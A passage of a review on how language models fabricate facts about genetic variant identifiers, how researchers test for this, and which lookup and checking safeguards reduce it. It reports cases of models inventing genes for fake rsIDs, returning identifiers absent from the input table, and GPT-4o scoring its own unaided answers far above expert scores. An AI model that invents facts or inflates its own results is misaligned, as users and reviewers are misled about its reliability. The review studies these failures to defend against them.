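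### Identifiers that do not exist

A user can ask the model which genes a set of invented rsIDs belong to. An rsID that dbSNP has never issued has no correct gene, so any gene the model names is fabricated. The invented rsIDs should have as many digits as the real ones, or their length may reveal that they are fake. The user should also check that dbSNP has no record of them, including among merged and withdrawn numbers.

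In the best-known test of this kind, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 medical queries, each containing one invented detail, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin". HealthDay (2025) reports that six chatbots accepted and elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. When the researchers added a one-line caution to use only clinically validated information and admit uncertainty, the overall rate fell to about 45%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from about 50% to under 25%.

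Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* quotes a researcher as saying that the caution cut errors "nearly in half". This describes GPT-4o better than the group. Without the caution, no model accepted more than 82% of the inventions, so the group's fall to 45% must be a smaller cut.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes this test as unlike real use because the researchers planted the falsehoods deliberately. However, a typo in an rsID can create the same situation by accident. Giving the model a list of column names is also similar to these queries in one respect, because the user presents every code as real and asks about something else.

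Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, varied how believable the inventions were. They made up 200 names of microbes in four sets of 50:

- two English words, such as "Blue Apple"
- two Latin words, such as "Corpus magnum"
- a real genus with an invented species, such as "Escherichia phantasmus"
- an invented genus with a real species, such as "Pseudobacterium coli"

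They asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each microbe as limited, intermediate or extensive. Two of the three prompts also let the model reply that it had no information. The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of replies, and the weakest did so in about 65%. If claims of limited knowledge also count as errors, error rates range from 0.5% to 92%. This stricter count treats even the most cautious answer available in the third prompt, "limited", as an error.

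A good score on microbes doesn't show that a model will do well on variants. The model can reject "Blue Apple" because it doesn't look like the name of a bacterium, but an invented rsID looks exactly like a real one.

A user can also test the model's selections directly with invented codes. Suppose the user gives the model several lists, each mixing 50 real and 50 invented rsIDs, and asks for the 15 most relevant to a disease in each. If the model is only guessing, an average of 7.5 picks per list will be invented. If it recognises 5 relevant variants and guesses the other 10, the average will be about 5.3. These cases are hard to distinguish with one list, but over 20 lists the expected totals are 150 and 105, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This test works even when no database records which variants are relevant.

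The test has to include real codes too, because a model that declines every question would pass a test made only of invented codes. Such a test can also miss errors on codes that the model half recognises. A model might answer wrongly about a moderately well-known rsID, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku credited a researcher with someone else's paper because the name was familiar.

### Hiding the names

A user can also replace each name with a meaningless code and see whether the predictions change. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave AI agents questions about gene activity in single cells and the data needed to answer them. The main agents ran on three Claude models, including Opus 5.5. On ten questions about genes, these agents were right 87% of the time even when the data was withheld. After the researchers replaced every gene symbol with a code, this fell to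 27%, close to chance. When the agents had the data, replacing the symbols barely changed their accuracy.

The agents could therefore have answered from the data, but the real names also let them answer from memory. To see which they did, Zhang and Li edited the data so that it supported a different answer. The agents followed the edited data in 58% of runs when they saw the real names and in 93% when they saw codes. For another run, the researchers deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing and chose it anyway, as "the only option left".

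The same logic applies to models that read DNA. BioReason predicts a disease from a DNA sequence and a text that includes the gene's name. In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) shuffled the DNA, and the model's accuracy stayed at 84.7%. Accuracy fell most when they removed the gene's name. When they paired the DNA of one case with the text of another, the model's answer matched the text 97.9% of the time. The DNA contained useful information, since a simple classifier could predict the disease from the same input, but it added little to BioReason's accuracy.

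Shuffling the DNA changed 101 of BioReason's 1,449 answers, even though the total score stayed the same. A user should therefore compare individual answers as well as the total score. Some answers may change by chance, so the user should first run the original version twice. Zhang and Li's agents gave the same answer in 98% of such repeats.

### Choosing the replacement codes

The choice of codes affects what the test measures. In *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Palayew, Wang and Bader (2025) used a language model to classify cells from lists of their most active genes. When they gave each gene one fixed code, accuracy fell moderately. When they gave it a new code at every mention, the model lost nearly all its ability to classify cells. Fixed codes remove the meaning of the names but still show which cells share active genes, while codes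 that change at every mention remove that information too. To measure knowledge of the names, a user should keep one code per gene.

Fixed codes cause a different problem if the model also trains on the renamed data. In *GenoMorph*, Halder, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) renamed every gene in a disease benchmark, so BRCA1, for example, became "gene_1". Their system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.97 to 0.95, and they conclude that the system reasons about biological pathways instead of recalling links between genes and diseases. But they used the same codes in the training and test data, so the system could have learned during training which disease goes with gene_1, just as it could with BRCA1. Using different codes in the test data would rule this out.

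Renaming can also damage the question. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a question about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. When a placeholder replaced "Europe", the model answered with a placeholder of its own. In another case, renaming happened to turn a wrong medical answer into a right one. A few changed answers are therefore weak evidence, and the user needs enough questions for such accidents to average out.

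A user can measure how much harm renaming does on its own by testing the model on a problem where knowing the names cannot help. *LUCA* (2026) describes such a test in an artificial world where gene names are assigned at random. Agents did about equally well with real human gene names and with codes such as G001, which suggests that renaming need not hurt performance when knowledge of the names is irrelevant.

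### Shuffling the names in a selection

When a model chooses columns by name alone, as in the first steps of FREEFORM, the user can shuffle the names among the columns so that the chosen names point to random columns. The user trains one classifier on the columns chosen under the real names and 19 more, each after a new shuffle. If the model's choices reflect no useful knowledge of the names, the first classifier has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all the others.

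This test shows whether the selection as a whole does better than chance, but not how many of the names the model has learned about. If the sample is too small or the variants predict the outcome poorly, a selection can fail the test even when the model has learned a lot about the variants. This may have happened with FREEFORM's hearing-loss data.

### Separating knowledge from leaked test data

A model might also predict well because its training text included the dataset itself, which researchers call contamination or leakage. Like knowledge of the names, contamination raises accuracy, but it will not help with predictions for new patients.

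Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested for leakage by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to reproduce public datasets. They showed the models the first rows of a file and asked for the next ones, then did the same from random places. They also hid one distinctive value in a row, such as a passenger's name, and asked the models to fill it in. In a fourth test, they asked for only the first token of the next row. The models could reproduce the opening rows of all six popular datasets tested and random rows of four of them, but showed no sign of having memorised five less accessible or newer ones.

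To measure the effect on predictions, the researchers presented each dataset in four formats. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy at predicting who survived in a list of Titanic passengers, which it had memorised, and who had a high income in ACS Income, US survey data from 2022 that it apparently had not memorised.

| Format | What changes | Titanic | ACS Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 96% | 78% |
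| Perturbed | A few unimportant digits, and any names or ID numbers | 82% | 78% |
| Task | Also the wording of column names and values, but not their meaning | 80% | 77% |
| Statistical | Column names become X1, X2 and so on, and numbers lose their units | 65% | 57% |

Changing unimportant digits should not affect a model that reasons from a passenger's age and ticket class. The 14-point fall on Titanic is therefore strong evidence that GPT-4 had recalled particular passengers. ACS Income shows no such fall. Both datasets show a large fall in the last step, which removes the meaning of the columns. That step also removes the units, so the loss of column names may not explain the whole fall.

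Later work found leakage that these tests miss. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) asked open models to choose a row's hidden values from five options, and to pick the real row out of five complete ones. They compared results on the original table with results on three altered versions: one with anonymous names and categories, one with the values in each column swapped for others, and one that drew each column's values independently, so that the rows no longer described real cases. They detected contamination in four of eight public datasets. One was Adult, a census dataset from which the same models could not reproduce a single row.

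Their threshold is low, because a model counts as contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing on the original table. A model could do that just by knowing which values are common. On Titanic, accuracy stayed fairly high when the rows were no longer real, so some of the accuracy came from such knowledge. Silvestri and colleagues also stress that their test can detect contamination but cannot rule it out. Researchers often skip such checks. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reports that five papers on language models for tables all used public datasets without testing for contamination.

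Genetic tables need a modified version of these tests because a cell that holds 0, 1 or 2 has no unimportant digits to change. The user can instead remove ID numbers, reorder the rows and columns, and ask the model to complete hidden cells. If accuracy falls after reordering, the model may have memorised the file. If it falls only when codes replace the rsIDs, the model was more likely relying on what it knows about the rsIDs.

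Hiding the names cannot distinguish general knowledge of a variant from memory of a paper that analysed the same dataset, because the model needs the rsID to recall either. Such a paper might list the best predictors, and choosing variants from that list would make the model's selection look better than it is. The safest check is to repeat the prediction on people whose data nobody had published before the model's training ended. Knowledge of the variants should still help there, but memory of the old results will help only to the extent that those results hold for new people.

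### Stated confidence

An easier check is to ask the model how confident it is. Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, tested whether a model's stated confidence is informative. They gave five models groups of genes that share a function, groups with half of their genes replaced by random ones, and entirely random groups. They asked each model to name a common function, rate its confidence from 0 to 1, and call the group a "system of unrelated proteins" if its confidence was zero.

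GPT-4's confidence was zero for 87% of the random groups and at least 0.82 for 96% of the real ones. The other models were often confident about random groups. In one example, Llama 2 70B gave a confidence of 0.87 for the real, mixed and random versions, while GPT-4 gave 0.92, 0.80 and 0. GPT-3.5 named the real groups about as well as GPT-4 but was much worse at judging its own answers. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its stated confidence is useful.

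The random groups consisted of real genes that had little to do with each other, so GPT-4 could reject a group using what it had learned about those genes. Recognising that it has no information about a code is a different task, so the result does not show how GPT-4 would rate its answers about random rsIDs.

Münch and colleagues asked models how much they knew about thousands of real bacterial species and compared the replies with the number of Google results for each species. Some models reported more knowledge of well-documented species, while others were overconfident about obscure ones. A user could ask a model about rsIDs in the same way and compare its replies with the number of papers on each. But a model that reports little knowledge of obscure variants can still be wrong about well-known ones, so the user would also need to ask questions with known answers.

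### Agreement between repeated answers

If a model is guessing, its answers may differ between attempts. A user can ask the same question ten times, in separate conversations and with the randomness setting above zero, and count how often the most common answer appears. FREEFORM's voting uses the same idea.

Semantic entropy refines this count by first grouping answers that mean the same thing. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then

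H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

The result is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out. The table compares it with the entropy of the exact wordings for four sets of ten invented replies to "Which gene is this variant in?"

| Ten replies | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "ALDH2" six times, "the ALDH2 gene" twice, "aldehyde dehydrogenase 2" twice | 1.37 | 0 |
| Ten different genes | 3.32 | 3.32 |
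| One wrong gene nine times, another once | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| "I don't know" ten times | 0 | 0 |

Grouping matters most for long answers, which can express one fact in many ways. If the prompt asks only for a gene symbol, semantic entropy adds little to a simple count. The user should remove abstentions first, because a model that always declines to answer also has zero entropy.

The third row shows the main weakness of both measures. They detect guessing only when the answers vary, but a model can make the same wrong guess every time. If a model does not recognise an rsID but gives one famous gene a probability of 80%, it will name that gene in eight of ten attempts on average, and the agreement will look like knowledge. ChatGPT's repeated wrong birthplaces for basketball players show that this risk is realistic. Asking a second model may not help if it favours the same genes.

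Zhang and Li found that repeated runs can agree on an answer without sound evidence for it. Their agents' runs agreed 93% to 100% of the time, but only 31% to 56% of runs gave a correct answer that also responded when the researchers removed the evidence and followed the data when they reversed it. The rest of the agreement could come from shared memory or ruling out the other options.

Asking the model about invented rsIDs can show whether it has a default guess. If it names the same gene for many of them, and does so as consistently as for real rsIDs, then consistent answers naming that gene are weak evidence that the model knows the identifier.

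The user can then use questions with known answers to find how much agreement to require before trusting an answer. They might find that answers repeated at least nine times out of ten are usually right, and then check this rule on variants not used to choose it. If 40 answers meet the rule and 2 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with an interval from 1% to 17%. The check should include enough rare variants, because a rule that works for famous ones may fail where the model repeats a default guess.

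## Which safeguards reduce fabrication, and where do they fail?

When a model lacks information about the identifiers in a dataset, a system can look them up and put the facts in the prompt. For a simple question about one rsID, this removes nearly all fabrication. It helps less when a variant has no useful record, when a paper uses an unexpected name for the variant, or when the answer requires reasoning as well as facts.

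### One rsID through a database lookup

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GeneGPT*, built an early system that lets a language model query NCBI's databases. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained partly on computer code. Their prompt explains how to request a record through a web address and gives worked examples. One example asks which gene rs1217074595 is associated with:

1. The model writes a web address that requests record 1217074595 from dbSNP, followed by an arrow.
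2. A program detects the arrow, pauses the model, sends the request and adds the returned record to the text.
3. The record lists the variant's position on chromosome 20, its two letters (G and A), its frequency (about 7 in a million) and its gene.
4. The model continues from the longer text and answers LINC01270.

The model can follow the same steps for a new variant without having read about it, but it must copy the number correctly into the address and find the gene in the record.

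Jin and colleagues tested GeneGPT on nine tasks from an early version of GeneTuring, with 50 questions each. The table compares GeneGPT, using its shorter prompt, with ChatGPT and the new Bing, a chatbot that could search the web.

| Task | ChatGPT | New Bing | GeneGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| rsID to gene | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| rsID to chromosome | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Ensembl ID to gene symbol | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
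| Gene to chromosome | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

The shorter prompt's two examples covered gene aliases and DNA sequences rather than SNPs, and the model adapted them to rsIDs. GeneGPT's average is well below its rsID scores because it did worse on several other tasks. It scored 0.44 at locating DNA sequences in the human genome, and 0.66 at both locating genes and naming the genes related to a disease.

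### Errors in the query

GeneGPT fails if the model writes a bad request, and some models do so often. In *Beyond GeneGPT*, Chen, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2025) replaced Codex with open models and tested them on the first ten questions of each task. Qwen2.5, with 72 billion weights, scored 0.89 on average, while Llama 3.1, with 70 billion, scored 0.19 and located none of the ten SNPs. A version of Qwen2.5 specialised for code could write the requests but did not extract the answers from the records. *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (2025), which tested how small a model can do this work, describes similar failures in smaller models, which built incorrect addresses or could not read the responses.

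The software around the model also affects accuracy. Abedini, Shami and Silvello (2026), in *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning*, rebuilt GeneGPT with GPT-4o-mini. With the original arrow method, the model scored 0.90 and 0.92 on the two SNP tasks, losing points because it sometimes wrote requests in the wrong form or got stuck in a loop. The same model scored 1.00 on both tasks in a version built on LangGraph, a standard framework for such systems.

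Names cause problems that rsIDs avoid. When Chen and colleagues asked for the official symbol of GalNAc-T4, Qwen did not account for capitalization and returned GALNT4 instead of POC1B-GALNT4. When they asked where the gene RGS16 lies, the model did not sort the search results by relevance, and the right record fell outside the five or ten the system fetched. An rsID leads directly to its record, so there are no results to rank.

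### Systems that write the query for the model

ChatTogoVar avoids badly written queries by extracting the identifier and fetching the record before the model receives the question. If the user gives an HGVS name, the system first uses an Ensembl tool to convert it to a position and a letter change. If the system finds no identifier, it passes the question to the model without a record, and the model answers from memory.

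Mitsuhashi and colleagues compared ChatTogoVar with GPT-4o, the model it runs on, and with VarChat, which summarises publications about a variant. Two experts scored the answers to 150 questions. ChatTogoVar gave the best answer to 135 of them, and its mean accuracy score was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 5.2 for VarChat and 2.4 for GPT-4o alone. ChatTogoVar did worst on questions comparing a variant with related ones, which TogoVar's records do not fully cover.

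GPT-4o wrongly placed rs34637584, the Parkinson's variant in LRRK2, in the cancer gene PTEN and linked it to a syndrome that PTEN mutations cause. GPT-4o can therefore fabricate facts even about a well-known rsID. Its wrong answer was a much-studied gene, as the results on basketball players' birthplaces would suggest.

The researchers also had GPT-4o score answers to a larger set of 1,500 questions. It gave its own unaided answers 5.9 for accuracy, while experts gave its unaided answers to the smaller set 2.4. A developer who relied on GPT-4o's scores would have underestimated how much the lookup helped.

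All 30 variants in the test came from recent publications, because the researchers wanted variants with valid records. The results therefore do not show what ChatTogoVar does when TogoVar has no record, or how well it handles the obscure variants that make up most of dbSNP.

*Precision Grounding* (Du, Nagy and colleagues, 2025) tested lookup on a harder task, writing a summary of a variant for clinicians. The researchers' tool, CATT, combines the ClinVar database with two others, ClinGen, which holds expert assessments of genes and variants, and GenCC, which covers links between genes and diseases. The user enters a variant's ClinVar number, and CATT produces files for the user to upload to the model. The researchers compared GPT-4o's summaries of 50 variants when it used these files and when it used web search.

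On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's summaries averaged 4.76 for accuracy and 4.94 for completeness with CATT, compared with 4.02 and 4.10 with web search. With web search, GPT-4o sometimes summarised the wrong variant or misclassified whether a variant causes disease. Du and colleagues saw neither error with CATT, though GPT-4o still sometimes overstated the evidence for harm, gave a wrong population frequency or used a wrong classification code. They tested only 50 variants, so the true rate of these serious errors with CATT could still be up to about 7%.

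### Why exact lookup suits codes

Many retrieval systems search by similarity of meaning. They convert each document and question into an embedding and return the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. This works well for ordinary language, where a search for heart attacks can find a document about myocardial infarction. But rs12913832 and rs12913831 look almost the same and have no meaning to distinguish them, so a search for one could return the record of the other.

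Similarity search returns the nearest document for every question, even if no document contains the answer. Unless the system rejects weak matches, the model will receive another variant's record and may answer from it. An exact lookup for a missing rsID returns nothing, which the system can treat as a signal to abstain.

Keyword search lies between the two. A common method, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The weight of a word is

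ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5))

where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. In an index of 190 million records, a word that appears in one record has a weight of 18.7, while a word that appears in half of them has a weight of 0.7. An rsID can therefore outweigh everything else in the question, provided that the index stores it as a single word.

Lu and Cosgun (2025), in *Boosting GPT models for genomics analysis*, built a keyword index of this size for GPT-4o. Without the index, the model named the right gene for fewer than 2% of random ClinVar variants. For variants in ten of the most studied genes, it was right 68% of the time when given the position, which can help a model that has learned roughly where a famous gene lies. Accuracy stayed low when the researchers gave the rsID instead.

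With the index, GPT-4o reproduced every field correctly for 100 variants from each of five sources. The researchers asked for these variants by position, so the result does not directly test lookup by rsID. They also fine-tuned GPT-4 on the records, but after training on 13 fields for each of 3,000 variants, it averaged only about 20% accuracy, even on variants from the training set.

*AutoPM3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing exact matching against similarity search. Its system checks, among other things, whether a paper mentions a given variant. It splits the text into passages and gives the model up to five of them. The standard version chose passages with a mix of BM25 and embeddings, while the improved version searched for the variant's name in several spellings, such as c.274G>T, Asp92Tyr and D92Y.

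| Model | Sensitivity with BM25 and embeddings | Sensitivity with name matching |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.786 | 0.932 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 0.643 | 0.902 |

Sensitivity is the share of papers mentioning the variant that the model recognised as doing so. The large gains show that even a capable model fails if it receives the wrong passages. But the standard version already included keyword search, so the experiment does not isolate the weakness of embeddings. It also used HGVS names instead of rsIDs.

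Results outside genetics are similar. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) found that BM25 beat embeddings on searches for specific entities but did worse on abstract ones. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) gives examples from code search. For a query containing the rare function name "simplify_regexp", BM25 scored a perfect 1.00 and embeddings scored 0.33. For a query made of more common words, BM25 scored 0 and embeddings scored 1.00. These examples are hand-picked, but they illustrate why a system might use exact lookup for the rsID in a question and similarity search for the rest.

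### Matching a paper to a variant

Looking up an rsID is simple in a database with one record per rsID. Papers are harder to search because they may describe the same variant by its rsID, its change to the DNA or protein, or an outdated name. A system that uses papers as evidence must first confirm that a paper is about the right variant.

*Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (Saadat and Fellay, 2026) describes AcmGENTIC, a system that collects a variant's alternative names, finds papers through LitVar and looks for laboratory experiments on the variant. In a separate step before interpreting an experiment, the model must match the paper's variant to the target and report which names matched. If it cannot match them, the system returns "not clear" instead of a conclusion.

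The researchers tested two OpenAI models on 466 pairs of papers and variants that expert curators had already linked. One model failed to match 26% of the pairs, and the other failed to match 30%. The next table, calculated from the paper's counts and rates, shows how the models did when they then judged whether the experiments found the variant damaging.

| Outcome | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
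| Right | 312 (67%) | 285 (61%) |
| Wrong | 25 (5%) | 11 (2%) |
| No conclusion | 129 (28%) | 170 (36%) |

The 96% accuracy for o4-mini covers only the pairs on which it reached a conclusion. It abstained more often than GPT-4o-mini and made fewer than half as many errors. The difference was greatest for variants that the experts considered harmless in these experiments. GPT-4o-mini called 22 of 35 such variants damaging, while o4-mini called 5 of 29 damaging.

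Curators had linked each paper to its variant, so most of the failed matches were missed evidence. False matches are more dangerous because they would attach one variant's results to another. This benchmark contained no papers about the wrong variant, so it could not measure false matches. Adding papers about neighbouring variants in the same gene would test whether the matching step prevents such errors.

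Li and colleagues included wrong pairs by shuffling the variants among papers. In 86% of cases, AutoPM3 was right about whether the paper mentioned the variant. Its matching rules show why it can both miss a mention and report a false one. If the system finds too few passages with the variant's full name, it accepts the position number alone, or even a slightly different one, because papers may count positions from different starting points. This finds more true mentions but can also match a neighbouring variant.

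Even an rsID does not always identify a single variant, because it can cover several alternative letters at the same position, and these may have different effects. A system should therefore also check which letter the patient carries and which one the paper tested.

### Checking the identifiers in an answer

Even with the right data in the prompt, a model can return identifiers that are not in that data. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of genes with statistics and asked them to select or rank genes using only the table. In the test for invalid identifiers, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 returned none, while Claude Opus 4.5 returned 20 per run that looked like real gene names but were not in the table.

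Repeating the question did not expose the problem, because the invalid names recurred across runs. Claude's answers to three other tasks also contained none of the correct genes, and one of those tasks was a simple filter that the other two models applied perfectly. This may be because Claude did not read the table properly in this setup. The study used one dataset, so it shows that the error can happen but not how common it is.

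A short program can catch this error by comparing the output with the input. Three checks catch different mistakes:

| Mistake in the answer | Check that the identifier exists | Check that it was in the input | Compare the claim with its record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code that no database has issued | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A real code from outside the dataset | Missed | Caught | Missed if the claim is true of that code |
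| A code from the dataset with the wrong gene | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| A code from the dataset with correct facts but no relevance to the disease | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The existence check is the weakest for rsIDs because dbSNP has over a billion of them, so a mistyped or invented number will often belong to a real variant. The input check is much stricter. An rsID drawn at random from dbSNP has only about a 1 in 110,000 chance of being in a dataset of 10,000 variants. When the task is to rank every item in a list, the program should also check for omissions, which were more common than additions in GPT-4's gene rankings.

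Checking identifiers cannot show whether a model chose sensibly. If FREEFORM's model picks an irrelevant variant from the dataset, the rsID is still valid, and the gene may be correct too. Testing the choice requires outcome data, which can be used, for example, to compare predictions made with the real names and with shuffled ones.

### What lookup leaves unsolved

Some questions have no answer in the database. In GeneGPT's test, all 17 errors on gene locations occurred because the model made a correct request but the results did not contain the answer. The dbSNP record for rs1217074595 has an empty field for clinical significance, so if a user asks which disease the variant causes, the model should say that dbSNP lists none. A model that answered from memory instead would be fabricating, and the real record beside its answer could make the fabrication more convincing.

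Abedini and colleagues tried to reduce such gaps by querying several databases at once. Their system, GenomAgent, averaged 0.93 on the nine tasks, compared with 0.83 for GeneGPT. They note that they cannot attribute the improvement to any one part of the design. Querying more databases cannot supply facts that nobody has established, such as the effects of most variants.

Records can also be wrong or contradict each other. ClinVar collects classifications from many laboratories, and one may call a variant harmful while another calls it uncertain. Du and colleagues warn that neither ClinVar nor GenCC is fully curated. A model that accurately summarises a wrong record will repeat its error, and one that merges two conflicting records may hide the disagreement. Showing each classification with its source and date would at least let the reader see the conflict.

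Models can also misread a correct record. In 50 two-step questions, GeneGPT had to find a SNP's gene and then describe what the gene does. It scored 0.55, and in all 29 answers with errors, it had failed to extract the function from the record. Long records make this more likely, because the model can lose track of the question. To address this, one part of GenomAgent writes a small program to extract the relevant fields.

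The last kind of error is faulty reasoning from correct facts. Lu and Cosgun found that GPT-4o did not consider that common variants are usually harmless, even though it could look up each variant's frequency. Similarly, adding gene names to the prompt did not improve FREEFORM's choice of hearing-loss variants. Knowing a variant's gene is not enough to determine how well the variant will predict an outcome in a particular group of people.

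### Combining a model with conventional methods

Letting a conventional program make the first selection can limit the damage from faulty reasoning. *LA-MARRVEL* (Lee, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does this for patients with rare diseases, who typically have variants in 800 to 1,500 genes. An existing program, AI-MARRVEL, ranks the genes and keeps the top 100. Claude Sonnet 4 then reorders them using the patient's symptoms and database facts about each gene, variant and disease. The system repeats the reordering ten times and combines the rankings by voting.

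On three groups of patients with known diagnoses, the system ranked the right gene first about 78% of the time, compared with about 50% for Exomiser and 12% to 15% for Claude models without the initial ranking and the added facts. The added facts had to be descriptive to help. Removing each disease's symptoms but keeping its name lowered performance nearly as much as removing all information about the diseases. Like an rsID, a name such as "Stormorken syndrome" gives the model little to compare with a patient.

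The model also made some good rankings worse. AI-MARRVEL had ranked the right gene first for 229 patients, and the model moved it down for 20 of them, or about 9%. A clinician who saw only the new ranking would not know that AI-MARRVEL had been right. Showing both rankings would reveal such changes.

One explanation in the paper shows how a model can stretch correct facts. The system correctly moved the gene CHD8 from thirteenth to first place and rated the match with the patient's symptoms "excellent". But one of its reasons does not support this ranking. It counted the pointed chin typical of the disease as "opposite but related" to the patient's short chin.

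For predictions from a table of data, the equivalent safeguard is to switch to data-driven methods such as lasso when the model lacks knowledge of the columns. The experiment on blood biomarkers supports this, because selection from the data beat the models' choices where published knowledge was sparse, but it did not test a rule for when to switch. The closest tested rule is the popularity threshold for retrieval on PopQA. A similar threshold for variants could use the number of papers on each rsID, calibrated on questions with known answers. Very small datasets would still be a problem, since data-driven methods also do badly on them.

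### Recording sources and involving experts

A reader can check an answer more easily if it shows which claims came from a database and which from the model's memory. ChatTogoVar's prompt tells the model to mark claims that rest on its own knowledge and to state when there are no data. The experts scored the answers on criteria including accuracy and evidence, but not on whether these labels were correct. A model could label a claim as coming from the database when it had recalled or invented it.

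Developers could test the source labels by deleting one field, such as the gene, from each record before giving it to the model. A reliable model would report the gene as missing or label its answer as coming from memory. If it still cited the database for the gene, its labels would be unreliable for that kind of claim.

Software can record some sources without relying on the model. It can save each request and the record it returned, with the date, and copy values such as the gene and position directly into the answer. AutoPM3 does part of this by showing the original table row beside its summary. Saadat and Fellay go further and recommend automatic checks that flag any claim the paper's text or figures do not support. Lee, Yao and colleagues recommend linking every claim to its evidence and showing where sources conflict. Both are proposals for future work.

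The CATT, AcmGENTIC, AutoPM3 and LA-MARRVEL papers all recommend that people check the output or assess the risks before anyone uses it for clinical decisions. This is sensible, but none of the studies measured how many errors a reviewer would catch. Experts in these tests mostly supplied the correct answers or graded the systems, whereas a busy reviewer in clinical work sees a fluent explanation and does not know whether it contains an error.

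Review also uses up some of the time the system saves. AutoPM3 takes a little over a minute to find evidence in a paper, while a professional typically takes more than an hour to read the paper and extract the evidence. If the reviewer has to read the whole paper to check the result, most of that saving disappears. A link to the exact table row or sentence makes checking faster, but it may discourage the reviewer from looking for evidence the system missed.

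Lee, Yao and colleagues call for studies that compare clinicians' accuracy and speed with and without the system, and for safeguards against automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily. Such a study could plant errors in some cases, such as pairing a real rsID with the wrong gene or with a paper about a neighbouring variant. The share of planted errors that reviewers caught would show how much protection expert review provides.
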